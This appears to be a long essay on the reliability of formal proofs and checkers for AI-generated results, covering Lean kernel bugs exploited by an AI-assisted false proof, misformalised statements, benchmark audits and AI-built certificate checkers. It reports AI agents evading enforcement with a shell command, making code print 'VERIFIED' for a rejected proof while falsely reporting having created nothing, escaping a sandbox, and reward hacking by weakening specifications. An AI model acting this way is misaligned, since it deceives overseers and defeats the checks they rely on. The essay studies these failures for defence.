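
The bug was in how the kernel handles nested inductive types. To check the type of trees whose nodes hold lists of trees, for example, the kernel replaces "list of trees" with a temporary type that it generates. Some types take an argument that none of their constructors uses. When the kernel replaced such a type, the argument disappeared and the kernel never checked it. The fix makes the kernel check these arguments too.

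Lean's front end already checked them, so ordinary source code could not have triggered the bug. Kumar's proof bypassed that check with code that sent the definition straight to the kernel. Comparator doesn't block this, because the exported file still contains the faulty definition and Lean's kernel accepts it again on replay.

Nanoda did check the unused argument, but it had a different bug. Some expressions extract a field from a record and include the name of the record's expected type. Nanoda did not check that name. Jeremy Chen had reported this bug, and Nanoda's fix came about a week before the report of the Lean bug, but the version that accepted Kumar's proof was a week old and lacked the fix. The argument that Lean's kernel ignored contained an expression that this version of Nanoda wrongly accepted.

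So one proof exploited unrelated faults in the two checkers, not the shared blind spots that DeMillo and Lipton blamed. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that his AI model had seen the report about Nanoda. Joachim Breitner suggests another explanation, that models strong enough to find the kernel bug had recently become available. Either way, anyone who relies on two checkers needs up-to-date versions of both, because attackers can use a published bug report to fool anyone who has not updated.

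A security advisory from Openwall (2026) compares the bug to an attack on a software supply chain. A project can import a library that contains a false theorem and build on it without anyone noticing. The advisory quotes Leo de Moura, Lean's creator, as saying that such cases are "going to keep happening."

### A bug that two checkers did share

Bug #14807 supports DeMillo and Lipton's argument better, because Lean's kernel and Nanoda both accepted the false proof for the same reason. Under Lean's rule of proof irrelevance, any two proofs of the same formula are equal, so Lean must prevent data from being extracted from a proof. Otherwise, someone could build two proofs of the same formula, one containing the number 0 and the other containing 1, and conclude that 0 = 1.

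The kernel prevents this with a guard that applies whenever an expression extracts a field from a proof of a proposition. To determine whether the guard applied, the kernel computed the type of the expression and checked whether the result was the type of propositions. Sometimes the computation got stuck before it reached a clear result, and the kernel then treated the case as not involving a proposition and skipped the guard. After the fix, the kernel rejects the expression in that case.

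A second change had to correct a copy of the faulty test in another kernel file. Selsam also submitted a second exploit, generated by OpenAI's internal models, that derives False without extracting a field. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "rec-of-subst-prop"* explains that the guard does not apply in that case, so a checker must reject the unclear type itself. The new rule does this and stops both exploits.

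A checker's independence from the official kernel was a poor guide to which bugs the two shared. Lean4Lean had the Collatz bug because its treatment of inductive types is a direct port of the official kernel's. Nanoda, a more independent implementation, did not have that bug. However, Nanoda did have bug #14807, which Lean's developers believe Lean4Lean did not. Running all three checkers would have caught #14807, and would also have caught the Collatz bug as long as Nanoda was up to date.

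### Accidents and attacks

A second checker helps far more against honest mistakes than against a determined attacker. Suppose, for illustration, that honest authors submit 10,000 faulty proofs and that each of two checkers wrongly accepts one faulty proof in 1,000. A single checker would accept about ten of them. If the two checkers' errors are independent, the chance that even one faulty proof passes both is only about 1 in 100.

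If the checkers share some bugs, the second may wrongly accept, say, one in ten of the faulty proofs that get past the first. Then about one of the 10,000 faulty proofs gets past both. That is a hundred times as many as with independent checkers, but a tenth as many as with one checker.

Lean's kernel and Nanoda are both public, so an attacker can test faulty proofs on them privately, as often as necessary, and submit only one that passes both. The error rate of 1 in 1,000 then offers no protection, and security depends on how much work it takes to find the bugs. If an AI needs 100 hours to find a usable bug in one checker, it needs about 200 hours for two and 300 for three. Each extra checker divides the number of accidents by a large factor but adds only a fixed amount to the attacker's work. If all the checkers share a bug, the attacker needs only 100 hours, however many checkers the user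 runs.

The attacker's work may be harder than this suggests, because the same proof must pass every checker, and a step that exploits a bug in one will normally fail in another. The Collatz bug was unusually easy to combine with a bug in another checker. Lean's kernel ignored the unused argument completely, so an attacker could fill it with whatever would exploit the other checker's bug.

Defenders can also use AI to search for bugs, as with Selsam's reports to Lean. Each bug they fix forces an attacker to find another. But defenders need to find every bug an attacker could use, while an attacker needs only one unfixed bug in the user's copy of each checker.

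### More checkers and more tests

After the Collatz case, Lean's developers promised to invest in more checkers and more tests. The Lean Kernel Arena collects both. In the round for Lean 4.35.0, it listed 36 checkers, some of them variants of the same program. They are written in languages including Rust, Haskell, COBOL and the typesetting language TeX.

The Arena runs each entry on 97 invalid proofs and 150 valid ones. It ranks entries first by how few invalid proofs they accept, then by how few valid ones they reject. In this round, 27 entries accepted no invalid proofs, though some declined a few, and the other nine accepted between one and six. The official kernel and Nanoda both rejected all 97.

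Several of the tests come from bugs found in 2026. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "nested-unused-param"* is based on the Collatz bug. Lean's kernel from version 4.28.0 accepts the test's invalid proof, while the current official kernel, Nanoda and Lean4Lean all reject it. Such tests prevent old bugs from returning and help developers of new checkers avoid repeating them. They are weak evidence of how a checker would fare against an AI looking for a bug nobody has found yet.

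The Arena also shows that rechecking now takes little computation. In the 2025 discussion of Rute's proposal, Chris Bailey, who wrote Nanoda, objected that replaying a large library in full was too slow for AI training. In the Arena's measurements, the official kernel takes about 34 minutes of processor time to check Mathlib and Nanoda takes 16 minutes, but the fastest entry takes 63 seconds.

Rute had proposed using a fast checker during training and slower, more rigorous ones for the results that people rely on. A model may still learn to exploit a bug in the fast checker, but the trainers will find out when the slower checkers reject its proofs. DeepSeek's training could not have revealed such cheating.

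### A bet on the next false proof

In September 2026 two specialists in formal methods bet $256 on whether a false AI-written proof would fool experts within a year. One works on security, and the other writes and reviews code that extends Lean. The security specialist wins if someone publishes an AI-generated Lean proof that passes Comparator, and at least two experienced Lean programmers examine and discuss it, but nobody finds its flaw for at least 48 hours. The flaw may be a bug in Lean or a theorem statement that subtly fails to express the intended claim.

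The security specialist expects AI companies to train their models heavily on Lean proofs, because a proof checker can reward a model automatically. Reinforcement learning regularly produces models that cheat, and a model trained against both a proof checker and a monitoring system might learn to deceive people too. The specialist says nobody outside OpenAI knows whether its models found all their Lean bugs at researchers' request or found some while cheating in training. The specialist also points to computer security in general, where attackers have exploited even the physics of memory chips.

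The Lean programmer agrees with much of this and expects both more soundness bugs and more cheating, but disagrees about whether a false proof could survive two days of close inspection. Lean lets users examine a proof in many forms, and an exploit that the kernel accepts tends to look wrong in some other form. For example, writing the faulty definition from the Collatz proof back out as ordinary source code produces an error in the front end. The editor also fails when displaying the definition. Code that bypasses Lean's normal checks has to call certain recognisable functions, whose names investigators can search for. They can also study the exported proof without running any of the attacker's code.

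The Collatz case gives some support to both sides. Three days passed between Kumar's publication and the bug report, longer than the 48 hours in the bet. But the security specialist says the case does not affect the bet's outcome, because anyone who reviewed the proof could find the cheat. The specialist predicts that a later false proof will survive such a review. The Lean programmer concedes that the argument barely addresses flawed theorem statements, and that a small exploit would be much harder to find in a very large proof. Trail of Bits mentions that Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines.

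The Lean programmer may well win the bet, but that would give limited reassurance about safety proofs. The bet concerns proofs that experts have a reason to examine, and a disproof of a famous conjecture makes them suspicious at once. Few people would closely examine a lemma stating that some part of a lift controller never overflows, so a proof like that has to be inspected automatically every time. Parts of this inspection could be automated, since a program can write every definition back out as source code and report any that the front end rejects. This would have caught the faulty definition in the Collatz proof even if nobody had been suspicious.

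## Valid proofs of the wrong statement

Even a bug-free kernel working in a consistent logic can accept a valid proof of the wrong formula. A *misformalisation* is a formal statement that does not express what its authors meant. Audits have found many of them, some in collections that researchers had used for years.

### The counter and the sorting program

The counter in the second section starts at 0 and adds 2 at each step, and a short proof shows that it never equals 7. Suppose the counter tracks the water level in a tank that overflows at any level above 6. After four steps the counter reaches 8 and the tank overflows. The proof is still valid because the counter is always even and so never equals 7, and a kernel that rechecked the proof would accept it again.

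An engineer could easily write "never 7" for such a tank. If the level rose one unit at a time, it would have to pass through 7 to go higher, so "never 7" and "never above 6" would be equivalent. They differ here only because the counter moves in twos. The right requirement, "never above 6", is false for this counter, so an AI asked to prove it would have failed, and the engineers would have had a reason to look at the design again.

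Sorting is a common exercise in program verification, and its specification is easy to get wrong. A first attempt might require only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, since an empty list has nothing out of order. The table shows which of four possible outputs for the input 3, 1, 3 satisfy the specification as it improves.

| Output | Ascending | Ascending, same length | Ascending, same length, same values | Ascending, each value as often as in the input |
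|---|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | accepted | rejected | rejected | rejected |
| 0, 0, 0 | accepted | accepted | rejected | rejected |
| 1, 1, 3 | accepted | accepted | accepted | rejected |
| 1, 3, 3 | accepted | accepted | accepted | accepted |

The specification in the last column fully determines the output, because a list of numbers can be put in ascending order in only one way. But it doesn't limit how long the program can take.

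People fill in missing requirements from common sense, often without noticing, so a programmer asked for a sorting program would not hand in one that always returns an empty list, even if the specification allowed it. An AI system trained to get code accepted might, because that program is the shortest one that passes and the easiest to prove correct.

### Other ways to misstate a requirement

The tank and the first sorting specification each lack a requirement. A statement can also fail because its assumptions contradict each other. Suppose the file for a lift with two brakes contains three assumptions: exactly one brake is engaged at every moment, both are engaged whenever the lift stands at a floor, and the lift starts at a floor. No lift can satisfy all three. Since every formula follows from a contradiction, one can prove from these assumptions both that the doors never open between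 floors and that they always do.

Such a theorem is *empty*, because it applies to nothing. It may not look suspicious, particularly if the conflicting assumptions are a hundred lines apart. Rute (2025), in *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, mentions inconsistent variables placed before a theorem as one of the simplest ways for an AI to make a Lean proof look believable when it isn't. A good defence is to give one example of a lift that satisfies all the assumptions, which proves that they can hold together. Someone should still look at the example, because it may be an odd one, such as a lift that never moves.

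A third kind of error comes from definitions. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0, because natural numbers cannot be negative. Suppose a specification measures heights in millimetres as natural numbers and allows the doors to open only if floor − position = 0. In Lean, this condition holds whenever the lift is at or above the floor, so the doors could open with the lift three metres too high. Lean users know this convention well, but a lift engineer has no reason to suspect it and, like most readers, would take the formula to mean that the lift is level with the floor.

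The last kind of error is in what the screen displays. Lean normally displays `1 / 2 ≠ 0` for the theorem that the real number one half is not zero. If a user types those characters back in, Lean interprets them as a formula about natural numbers, which is false because natural-number division rounds 1 / 2 down to 0. Freek Wiedijk's *Pollack-inconsistency* (2012) named this problem after Randy Pollack, who had written about what it takes to believe a machine-checked proof. A system is *Pollack-consistent*, roughly, if it correctly reads back the formulas it has printed. Wiedijk showed with examples that many proof assistants were not. He proposed a small change to the printing code so that it reads each formula back before displaying it and adds detail if the result is different.

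Reading back would not catch the redefined plus sign from the previous section. The plus sign means multiplication in that file, so the formula would read back unchanged. Catching the redefinition requires comparing the statement with a trusted one, as Comparator does.

### What audits have found

The miniF2F benchmark is a set of 488 school and olympiad mathematics problems with formal statements. AI developers have used it since 2021 to measure how well their systems prove theorems. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (Azim Ospanov, Farzan Farnia and Roozbeh Yousefzadeh, 2025) compared each formal statement in the Lean version with the problem in English and found discrepancies in more than half of the problems. Some are errors, and others are simplifications that make the formal problem easier than the original.

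These discrepancies distorted measurements of AI systems. The best reported scores were 97% for translating problems into Lean and 69% for proving them, so one might expect a system that does both to solve about two thirds. When Ospanov and colleagues counted only proofs that matched the English problem, the best combination solved about 40%. On their corrected version of the problems, it solved 70%. The score rose because the translators and provers were now working on the same problems, not because the provers had improved.

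Paul Erdős left hundreds of open problems, and several groups have written formal versions of them for AI systems to attempt. Problem 124 starts with some whole numbers d, all at least 3, for which the fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1. For example, 3, 4 and 7 qualify because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. The question is whether every sufficiently large number is a sum of powers of the chosen numbers, with each power used at most once. In November 2025, Harmonic's AI system Aristotle produced a Lean proof within hours, and reports that an Erdős problem had been solved spread quickly.

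The version that Aristotle proved counts 1 as a power of every number, which makes the problem much easier. For 3, 4 and 7, the powers in order of size are 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16 and so on, and none of them exceeds the sum of those before it by more than 1. Brown's criterion, a known result, then implies that every whole number is a sum of this kind. The same holds for any permitted choice of numbers. The powers of d below x add up to at least (x − 1)/(d − 1), so if the fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1, all the powers below x add up to at least x − 1. The harder version, which leaves out the 1s, was still open.

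According to the mathematician Terence Tao, Erdős posed the problem in three papers and omitted a key hypothesis in two of them. The formal statement was therefore a fair translation of what Erdős wrote in those two papers, and an auditor who compared the Lean file with them would have approved it.

Mistakes about what a question means also occur without formal language. Tony Feng, Trieu Trinh and colleagues, in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (2026), had experts grade 200 answers that a Google model gave to open Erdős problems. The experts judged 63 technically correct, but only 13 of those answered the intended question. The other 50 relied on a loophole in the wording or a misreading of it. Lean's kernel would have accepted faithful translations of those 50.

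VERINA (Ye and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models can write software specifications, using 189 programming tasks in Lean. It checks whether each AI-written specification accepts examples of right behaviour and rejects examples of wrong behaviour. In the first published results, the best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, wrote correct code for 61% of the tasks and correct specifications for 51%, with one attempt at each.

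CLEVER (Thakur and colleagues, 2025) has a stricter test. Each of its 161 problems has a hidden specification written by people, and a model's specification counts only if Lean accepts a proof that the two are equivalent. The model must then write a program and prove it correct. The models tested in 2025 completed the whole task for at most one problem. This low score partly reflects how hard the equivalence proofs were for those models, so it does not mean that nearly all their specifications were wrong. Models have become far better at writing proofs since then, and both sets of scores are probably out of date.

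The largest of these collections, *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc and colleagues, 2025), has Tegmark among its authors and contains 12,504 formal specifications in three languages. The model is given a specification and writes a program and a proof that the program meets it. Off-the-shelf models succeeded on 27% of the tasks in Lean and 82% of those in Dafny, a language in which automatic tools do more of the proving. Adding a description of the task in ordinary English made no significant difference. The models apparently needed only the formal specification, so a success is no evidence that the program does what the English describes.

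### OpenAI's October 2026 mathematics release

DeMillo and Lipton were responding to the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI published on 6 October 2026, which fall into 372 families of related results. Kang and Kim note that the unreleased model behind them had worked on about four thousand problems. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who are learning Lean, says that around 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code. It says that Lean code contains an important signal, but that readers need to run some tests first if an AI wrote it. Nobody had yet run those tests systematically on OpenAI's release.

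According to a passage from the post quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), around 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code (about 13%) had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. Paper 194, for example, claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean file is the paper's Corollary 5.4, which is an impressive result but not the conjecture.

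OpenAI never claimed that the code covered the main theorems, and according to the post, the company published before some of the formalisations were finished. So these 38 cases involve no deception and no false theorem, but they show how easily a checked file next to a bold claim can mislead a reader. A safety certificate could mislead in the same way if it were attached to a whole lift but its theorem covered only the door motor.

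According to Kang and Kim, OpenAI's catalogue of the Lean files lists its own review status as unchecked. This refers to the translation into Lean, since Lean had already checked the proofs. One of the files states that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros in a certain region, which would be a historic result. A person has to read the definition in Mathlib to confirm that the function in the file is the one number theorists study. For an earlier OpenAI release of twelve main results, the corresponding entry was "agent-reviewed", which noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* takes to mean that peer review had yet to begin.

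The release also contains evidence for formal proof. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error, and Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that the company revised another fourteen. None of the three withdrawn papers had Lean code. A kernel catches a sign error that breaks an argument, but not a hypothesis missing from the statement.

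### A correct theorem with a different proof

The dispute over OpenAI's September 2026 proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, concerns a different kind of mismatch, between OpenAI's long paper and the Lean formalisation published with it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared parts of the two in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. They found that one lemma in the paper bounds m derivatives of a function using m + 4 derivatives of another function, while the closest Lean theorem needs m + 5 and is therefore weaker. Elsewhere, the Lean code proves a different bound by a different argument.

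In their simplest example, they gave GPT-6 Astra a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1, with a faulty proof based on the wrong factors, and asked for the proof in Lean. The model returned a correct Lean proof that used the right factors, so its "translation" was valid even though the original argument was not. Training and prompting encourage this. If the model may keep revising until Lean accepts the result, nothing in the procedure tests whether the reasoning still matches the original author's.

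Bastounis and colleagues conclude that the Lean code shows only that the theorem is correct, and that the paper could still contain errors. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the code does reflect a solution of the problem, and that OpenAI considers it possible that its models found two distinct proofs. A mismatch between the paper and the code matters a great deal to mathematicians who want to learn the method. It is harmless by itself to someone who needs only a true safety theorem, but it becomes dangerous if engineers rely on the prose for details. For instance, a report might state that the brakes respond within four seconds when the formal lemma proves only that they respond within five.

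Translating the Lean proof back into English and comparing the two texts does not solve the problem, because somebody then has to check the second translation. Bastounis and colleagues also argue that resolving ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem. Like the theorem about containing superintelligence, their argument leaves open whether people can resolve the ambiguities in one particular page.

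### Models that change the statement

In the polynomial example, the theorem was fixed and the model could change only the proof. If a model can also edit the statement, the same trial and error can produce a weaker theorem, because weaker theorems are usually easier to prove. The compiler developer quoted in the first section warned of this. A loop that keeps whatever the checker accepts will collect weak specifications along with good proofs.

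Researchers who build such loops have had to take precautions. AlphaVerus (Aggarwal, Parno and Welleck, 2024) improves at writing verified Rust programs by learning from its own accepted output. One of its three phases filters out misaligned specifications and programs to prevent reward hacking, which is success at the measured task without success at the intended one. Without this filter, a specification like the first one for sorting could enter the training data as an example of good work.

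Comparator stops this kind of weakening, but someone still has to write the trusted statement. Rute points out that the trusted file can itself be a misformalisation. If the same AI drafts that file, the weakening may happen earlier.

### How to check a specification

The obvious remedy is to have people read the theorem statement. For large AI-written proofs, Rute (2025) suggests in *Checking large AI generated projects* that a program trace the main theorem back through all the definitions it uses and copy them into a short file, leaving out the proofs and any lemmas used only in the proofs. People then inspect this file, and software confirms that the full project proves exactly what the file states. An AI-written proof of a strong form of the prime number theorem prompted the suggestion. The theorem's statement needed only one definition from outside Mathlib.

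Such a short file depends on a good library. Formal Conjectures, Google DeepMind's collection of open problems in Lean, had over 4,000 lines of supporting files at the end of 2025, according to a participant in a discussion Rute started about unsolved problems. A mistake in any definition there could affect every problem that uses it. Rute also asks whether one can blindly trust Mathlib's definitions, and suggests tracing them back to definitions that many people have used in many theorems.

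A specification can also be tested by checking that it accepts examples of good behaviour and rejects examples of bad behaviour, as the rows of the sorting table do. These tests take little effort, and people who can't read Lean can judge the examples. But somebody has to think of the right bad example. For the tank, a tester might try the sequence 5, 6, 7, which "never 7" correctly rejects, and be satisfied. "Never 7" wrongly accepts 4, 6, 8, but a tester who thinks of the level as rising one unit at a time won't try that sequence.

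*Mutation* produces bad examples automatically. An engineer or a program deliberately changes the system, such as by making the counter add 4 instead of 2, and tries to prove the altered version safe. The proof still succeeds because the counter is still even. Anyone who expected the doubled flow rate to matter has a reason to reread the specification. The engineer or program can also mutate the statement by replacing its conclusion with the opposite. If both versions can be proved, the assumptions contradict each other.

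Mutation gives useful information mainly when the proof still succeeds for the altered program. If it fails, the change may have violated the specification, or the AI may just not have found a proof. Even a success may not indicate a flaw in the specification, since many changes to a program are harmless. People have to sort through the results, and for a large system there may be thousands.

Engineers can also check a specification by proving consequences that should follow from it. A correct specification for the tank should imply that the level never reaches 10. "Never 7" does not imply this, and looking for the reason reveals the mistake. For definitions, Rute recommends the method of the Liquid Tensor Experiment, a large formalisation project that accompanied its definitions with theorems showing that they behave as mathematicians expect. Ideally, only the intended definition satisfies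 all of these theorems. An untrusted AI can supply the proofs, but people have to read the test theorems and know enough about the subject to choose good ones.

The last remedy is to have two people or teams formalise the same requirement separately and then prove the two versions equivalent. CLEVER grades models this way. If one team writes "never 7" and the other writes "never above 6", the proof fails at 8, which only the first version allows, and the teams discover that they disagree. An AI can do this proving too. This is an excellent check for accidental mistakes, since two people rarely make the same typing error or forget the same case.

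It works less well when both teams start from the same flawed source. Two careful translations of Erdős's later papers would have been equivalent, and both would have lacked the missing hypothesis. Two AI models trained on similar data may also misread a sentence in the same way. The teams should also compare the specifications without assuming anything about the system. If they assume that the level rises one unit at a time, "never 7" and "never above 6" are equivalent, and the check passes.

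### When a statement is easier to check than its proof

Defenders of formal proof can reasonably reply that a statement is usually far shorter than its proof, so people can concentrate on it. For OpenAI's earlier release, noze points out that anyone checking the translation has to read twelve statements instead of 249 pages. DeMillo and Lipton complain that mathematicians must spend days examining an AI's definitions, but this still saves time if the alternative is months spent on the proof.

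The reply is most convincing for famous problems. Elliot Glazer, a participant in Rute's discussion of unsolved problems, thinks people have by now thoroughly scrutinised the Lean statement of the Riemann hypothesis. It uses standard definitions, and thousands of mathematicians know what it should mean. In the same discussion, Timothy Chow contrasts this with an ordinary lemma in a new preprint. He writes that even if the author is honest and helpful, an average referee will find it very hard to make sure that the Lean theorem matches the one in the text.

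Some safety specifications resemble the famous problems. For example, "No program can write to another program's memory" uses a few concepts that computer scientists have defined many times. Many products can use the same specification, so enough people may read it to find its mistakes. Similarly, the pitfalls of the sorting specification are well known after decades of use in textbooks.

Most safety specifications are more like Chow's lemma. They are written for one system, few people outside the project have reason to read them, and the important terms may have no accepted definition. Tyler Josephson, who was preparing to formalise parts of science on a large scale, told Rute that he expected many custom definitions and a literature much less precise than that of mathematics. Engineering documents are rarely more precise. Kang and Kim make the same point about the sandbox from which OpenAI's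 agents escaped in July 2026. A proof would have shown that the sandbox met a formal specification, but not that the specification meant "no escape".

Length is also a poor guide to how hard a specification is to check. "The counter is never 7" is short and clear, and every reader would understand it. But to see that it is wrong, a reader has to know that the tank overflows above 6 and that the water rises two units at a time. Neither fact is in the statement, so at least one reader has to know how the tank works.

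## Tools that deliver a proof with each result

In the 1990s George Necula and Peter Lee built a system in which an untrusted party supplies a program with a machine-generated safety proof, and the recipient runs the program only after checking the proof. The shared specification was an operating system's rules about memory. The system was an early working version of what Tegmark and Omohundro now propose for AI.

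### Proof-carrying code

Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, worked with packet filters, small programs that select which network traffic an application receives. A filter runs fastest inside the operating system, but a faulty one could overwrite anything in memory there. Their method, *proof-carrying code*, has four steps:

1. The operating system publishes a *safety policy*, for example that a filter may read only the packet and write only to a small scratch area.
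2. A program called the *verification-condition generator* goes through the filter's machine code and produces a formula. If the formula is true, the filter obeys the policy.
3. The filter's author finds a proof of the formula, usually with an automatic prover, and attaches it to the code.
4. The operating system runs its own copy of the generator on the code it received and checks that the attached proof proves the resulting formula.

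Suppose a filter takes a number h from the packet's header and reads the eight bytes starting at position h. If the packet has L bytes, the generator produces the obligation h + 8 ≤ L. Nobody can prove this, because h may be too large. If the filter first tests whether h + 8 ≤ L and skips the read when the test fails, the obligation becomes (h + 8 ≤ L) → (h + 8 ≤ L), which is trivial. An attacker can't attach the proof of a harmless filter to a harmful one, because the generator in step 4 produces the obligation from the code that arrived.

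The prover took 5 to 10 seconds to produce a proof without help, according to Lee (1996). When it got stuck, usually on a fact about arithmetic, the programmer supplied the fact and the system stored it. Each filter's proof was checked only once, which took 1 to 3 milliseconds. The filter then ran at full speed with no further checks, and Necula and Lee found it faster than filters made safe by the other methods of the time.

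The generator was the weak point, because a mistake in it could produce a formula whose proof does not show that the filter is safe. Special J, a later system for Java programs, required the recipient to trust a generator of about 23,000 lines of C and a set of built-in rules about types. Christopher League, Zhong Shao and Valery Trifonov found an error in those rules in the early 2000s. If a rule is wrong, unsafe code can come with a proof that passes every check.

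Andrew Appel led a project at Princeton from 1999 to 2005 to remove such rules from the trusted base. *Foundational Proof-Carrying Code* describes the project's aim as machine-checked security proofs "from the foundations of logic". The trusted part defines what each machine instruction does and what counts as safe, in ordinary higher-order logic. Any rule about types must then be proved as a lemma, so a mistake like the one in Special J would make the proof fail. Appel's group got the trusted base, including the checker, below 2,700 lines, but the people who produced the proofs had much more to prove. Other researchers kept the generator and proved it correct in Isabelle.

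### Certificates from solvers

Most automatic program verifiers now pass their proof obligations to a *solver*. A SAT solver takes a propositional formula and looks for values of its variables that make it true. If it finds some, anyone can check them by substitution. If it reports that the formula is *unsatisfiable*, meaning that no combination of values makes it true, the answer alone contains nothing to check. Verifiers depend on this second kind of answer because they use the solver to show that a program cannot violate its specification.

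Many SAT solvers can write a *certificate*, a proof that the formula is unsatisfiable. The example below, from *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026), is in a format called LRAT. Each line is a *clause*, a list of alternatives, at least one of which must hold.

| Line | Clause | Justification |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | x or y | given |
| 2 | x or not y | given |
| 3 | not x or y | given |
| 4 | not x or not y | given |
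| 5 | x | lines 1, 2 |
| 6 | (empty) | lines 5, 3, 4 |

To check line 5, the checker assumes that x is false. Line 1 then forces y to be true, which makes line 2 false, so x must be true. For line 6, the empty clause, line 5 forces x to be true, line 3 forces y to be true, and line 4 is then false. An empty clause has no alternatives and can never hold, so no values satisfy all four given clauses. The justifications list the lines in the order the checker uses them, so it never has to search. This keeps the checker simple even for enormous certificates. Philipp's tests included certificates of up to 4.6 gigabytes.

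An *SMT solver* also handles numbers and other kinds of data. Suppose x + 2y ≤ 5, x ≥ 2 and y ≥ 2. The solver can certify that these inequalities conflict by giving a multiplier for each, here 1, 1 and 2. Multiplying the last two by their multipliers and adding the results gives x + 2y ≥ 6, which contradicts the first. Finding the right multipliers for thousands of inequalities may take a lot of work, but checking them takes only multiplication and addition. A certificate for a whole SMT answer combines steps like this one with clause steps like those in the table.

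### Checkers written by AI agents

Few verification tools check proof certificates for every answer. Verus, a verifier for Rust programs, accepts a program if the SMT solver z3 returns "unsatisfiable" for each of its queries. A bug in z3 could therefore let an AI system that is rewarded when Verus accepts its code earn the reward for incorrect code. Tobias Philipp, of the German security company secunet, set out to remove z3 from the trusted base using AI agents.

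The agents, mostly copies of Claude Opus 5.5, wrote every proof and every line of code. A person decided what to build and reviewed the specifications, but no person read the rest. For each certificate format, the agents first wrote a specification and a simple checker in Isabelle, with a proof that the checker is sound. For most formats, they also wrote a second, faster checker in Rust and verified it with Verus. They modified z3 so that it writes a certificate with each "unsatisfiable" answer. Where z3 can't yet justify a step, it leaves an explicit hole in the certificate, and the checker rejects any certificate with a hole.

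Verifying the fast checkers with Verus would have brought z3 back into the trusted base, so the agents also certified z3's answers that Verus had relied on. All 3,726 queries from the three Rust checkers and 17 example programs passed. Two separate checkers accepted 3,710 of them, and a third chain of tools handled the other 16. Certification took 22 minutes, compared with 23 for the original verification. The speed is encouraging, but the example programs came from Philipp's own tutorial and an agent's survey of Verus's features. He notes that the result is not an estimate of how much arbitrary Verus code the format would cover.

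Philipp's agents built the same kind of chain for *answer-set programming*, a language for problems with many interacting rules. Security analysts can use it to check whether any attack exists within a given number of steps, or whether a set of countermeasures is the cheapest. Both checkers accepted 15,662 of the 15,693 results for which the solver attempted a proof.

The new checkers also exposed errors in older tools. One part of drat-trim, a standard checker for SAT certificates, accepted an empty clause without justification, and so "verified" that a satisfiable formula was unsatisfiable. The main drat-trim program read numbers with a leading zero as octal, so it interpreted "not x10", written with 010, as "not x8" and found a false contradiction with x8. Z3 and several other solvers wrongly answered "unsatisfiable" on certain unusual inputs. Philipp reported most of these defects on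 18 November 2026, and within three days the developers of Z3 and of the answer-set solver clasp had fixed several.

A solver called Sundance had a different defect. SMT files can add an assumption temporarily and withdraw it later, but Sundance ignored the withdrawal. For a file that first assumed x = 1, withdrew this, and then assumed x = 2, it answered "unsatisfiable" and supplied a valid proof that x can't be both 1 and 2. Philipp's verified checker accepted the proof because it was correct, even though it was for the wrong problem. As in the packet-filter example, the recipient has to derive the formula from the original input instead of relying on the producer's version.

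### What Philipp still trusts

Each result comes with a *trust manifest*, a list of everything a user still has to take on trust. It includes Isabelle's kernel, several compilers, and the part of Verus that translates Rust into logical obligations. The agents' project adds its own trusted code:

| Trusted part | Non-blank lines |
|---|---|
| Specifications in Isabelle | 2,546 |
| Copies of the specifications for Verus | 2,538 |
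| Parsers and surrounding code for the Isabelle checkers | 5,649 |
| Parser for the fast SMT checker | 1,659 |
| Code of the fast checkers that reads input and prints verdicts | 1,150 |
| Tools that enforce the rules on the agents | 1,357 |

That is about 15,000 lines, compared with more than 130,000 lines of Isabelle and Rust that the agents wrote. Even without the compilers and Verus, it is over five times the size of Appel's trusted base.

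Verus's translation of programs into z3 queries is a risk. Philipp knows of three bugs in the version he used, each of which lets an ordinary program pass verification with a false claim. In those cases the query Verus sends to z3 is unsatisfiable, so the certificate is correct even though the claim is false. Philipp's own results have some protection, because a checker from Isabelle, which does not run on Verus, must also accept each certificate counted in them. Users who verify new programs with Verus do not get that protection.

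Philipp then tried to defeat his own safeguards. The verified checkers rejected every false certificate, but the tools that enforced rules on the agents missed many of the planted defects. For example, they stopped an agent from editing a protected specification in the normal way, but not with a simple shell command. In another case, a change to the unverified printing code made the program print "VERIFIED" for a proof that the checker had rejected. The agent that wrote this change stated in its final report that it had created nothing. Philipp fixed the gaps he found, but the enforcement tools still run under the agents' own user account, so an agent that tried to disable them might succeed.

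The agents' own tests were also poor evidence, because they passed even though a translation component had a flaw that allowed false results. Separate reviewing agents found the flaw by building counterexamples. Nearly all the authoring and reviewing agents were the same model, so they may share blind spots. Shared blind spots matter less for proofs, because the programs that check proofs do not depend on the model, but there is no similar protection when the author and the reviewer both misread a specification.

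### Neural networks and rounding

The multipliers from the SMT example can also certify facts about neural networks. Most verified networks are built from *ReLUs*, units that compute max(0, z) for an input z. For example, a simple network might have one input x between −1 and 1 and the output y = max(0, x) + max(0, −x). We can prove that y never exceeds 1 by assuming y > 1 and finding a contradiction in each of two cases. If x ≥ 0, then y = x, so x > 1, which contradicts x ≤ 1. If x < 0, then y = −x, so x < −1, which contradicts x ≥ −1. Within each case, every condition is a linear inequality, so a certificate needs only the list of cases and the multipliers for each one.

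In 2022 Omri Isac, Clark Barrett, Min Zhang and Guy Katz added proof certificates to Marabou, a verifier for neural networks. They tested it on networks from an aircraft collision-avoidance system, each with 300 ReLUs. The original checker was a C++ program that used floating-point arithmetic, which is subject to rounding errors. Remi Desmartin and colleagues later wrote another checker in Imandra, a proof assistant that computes with exact numbers, and proved the checker correct.

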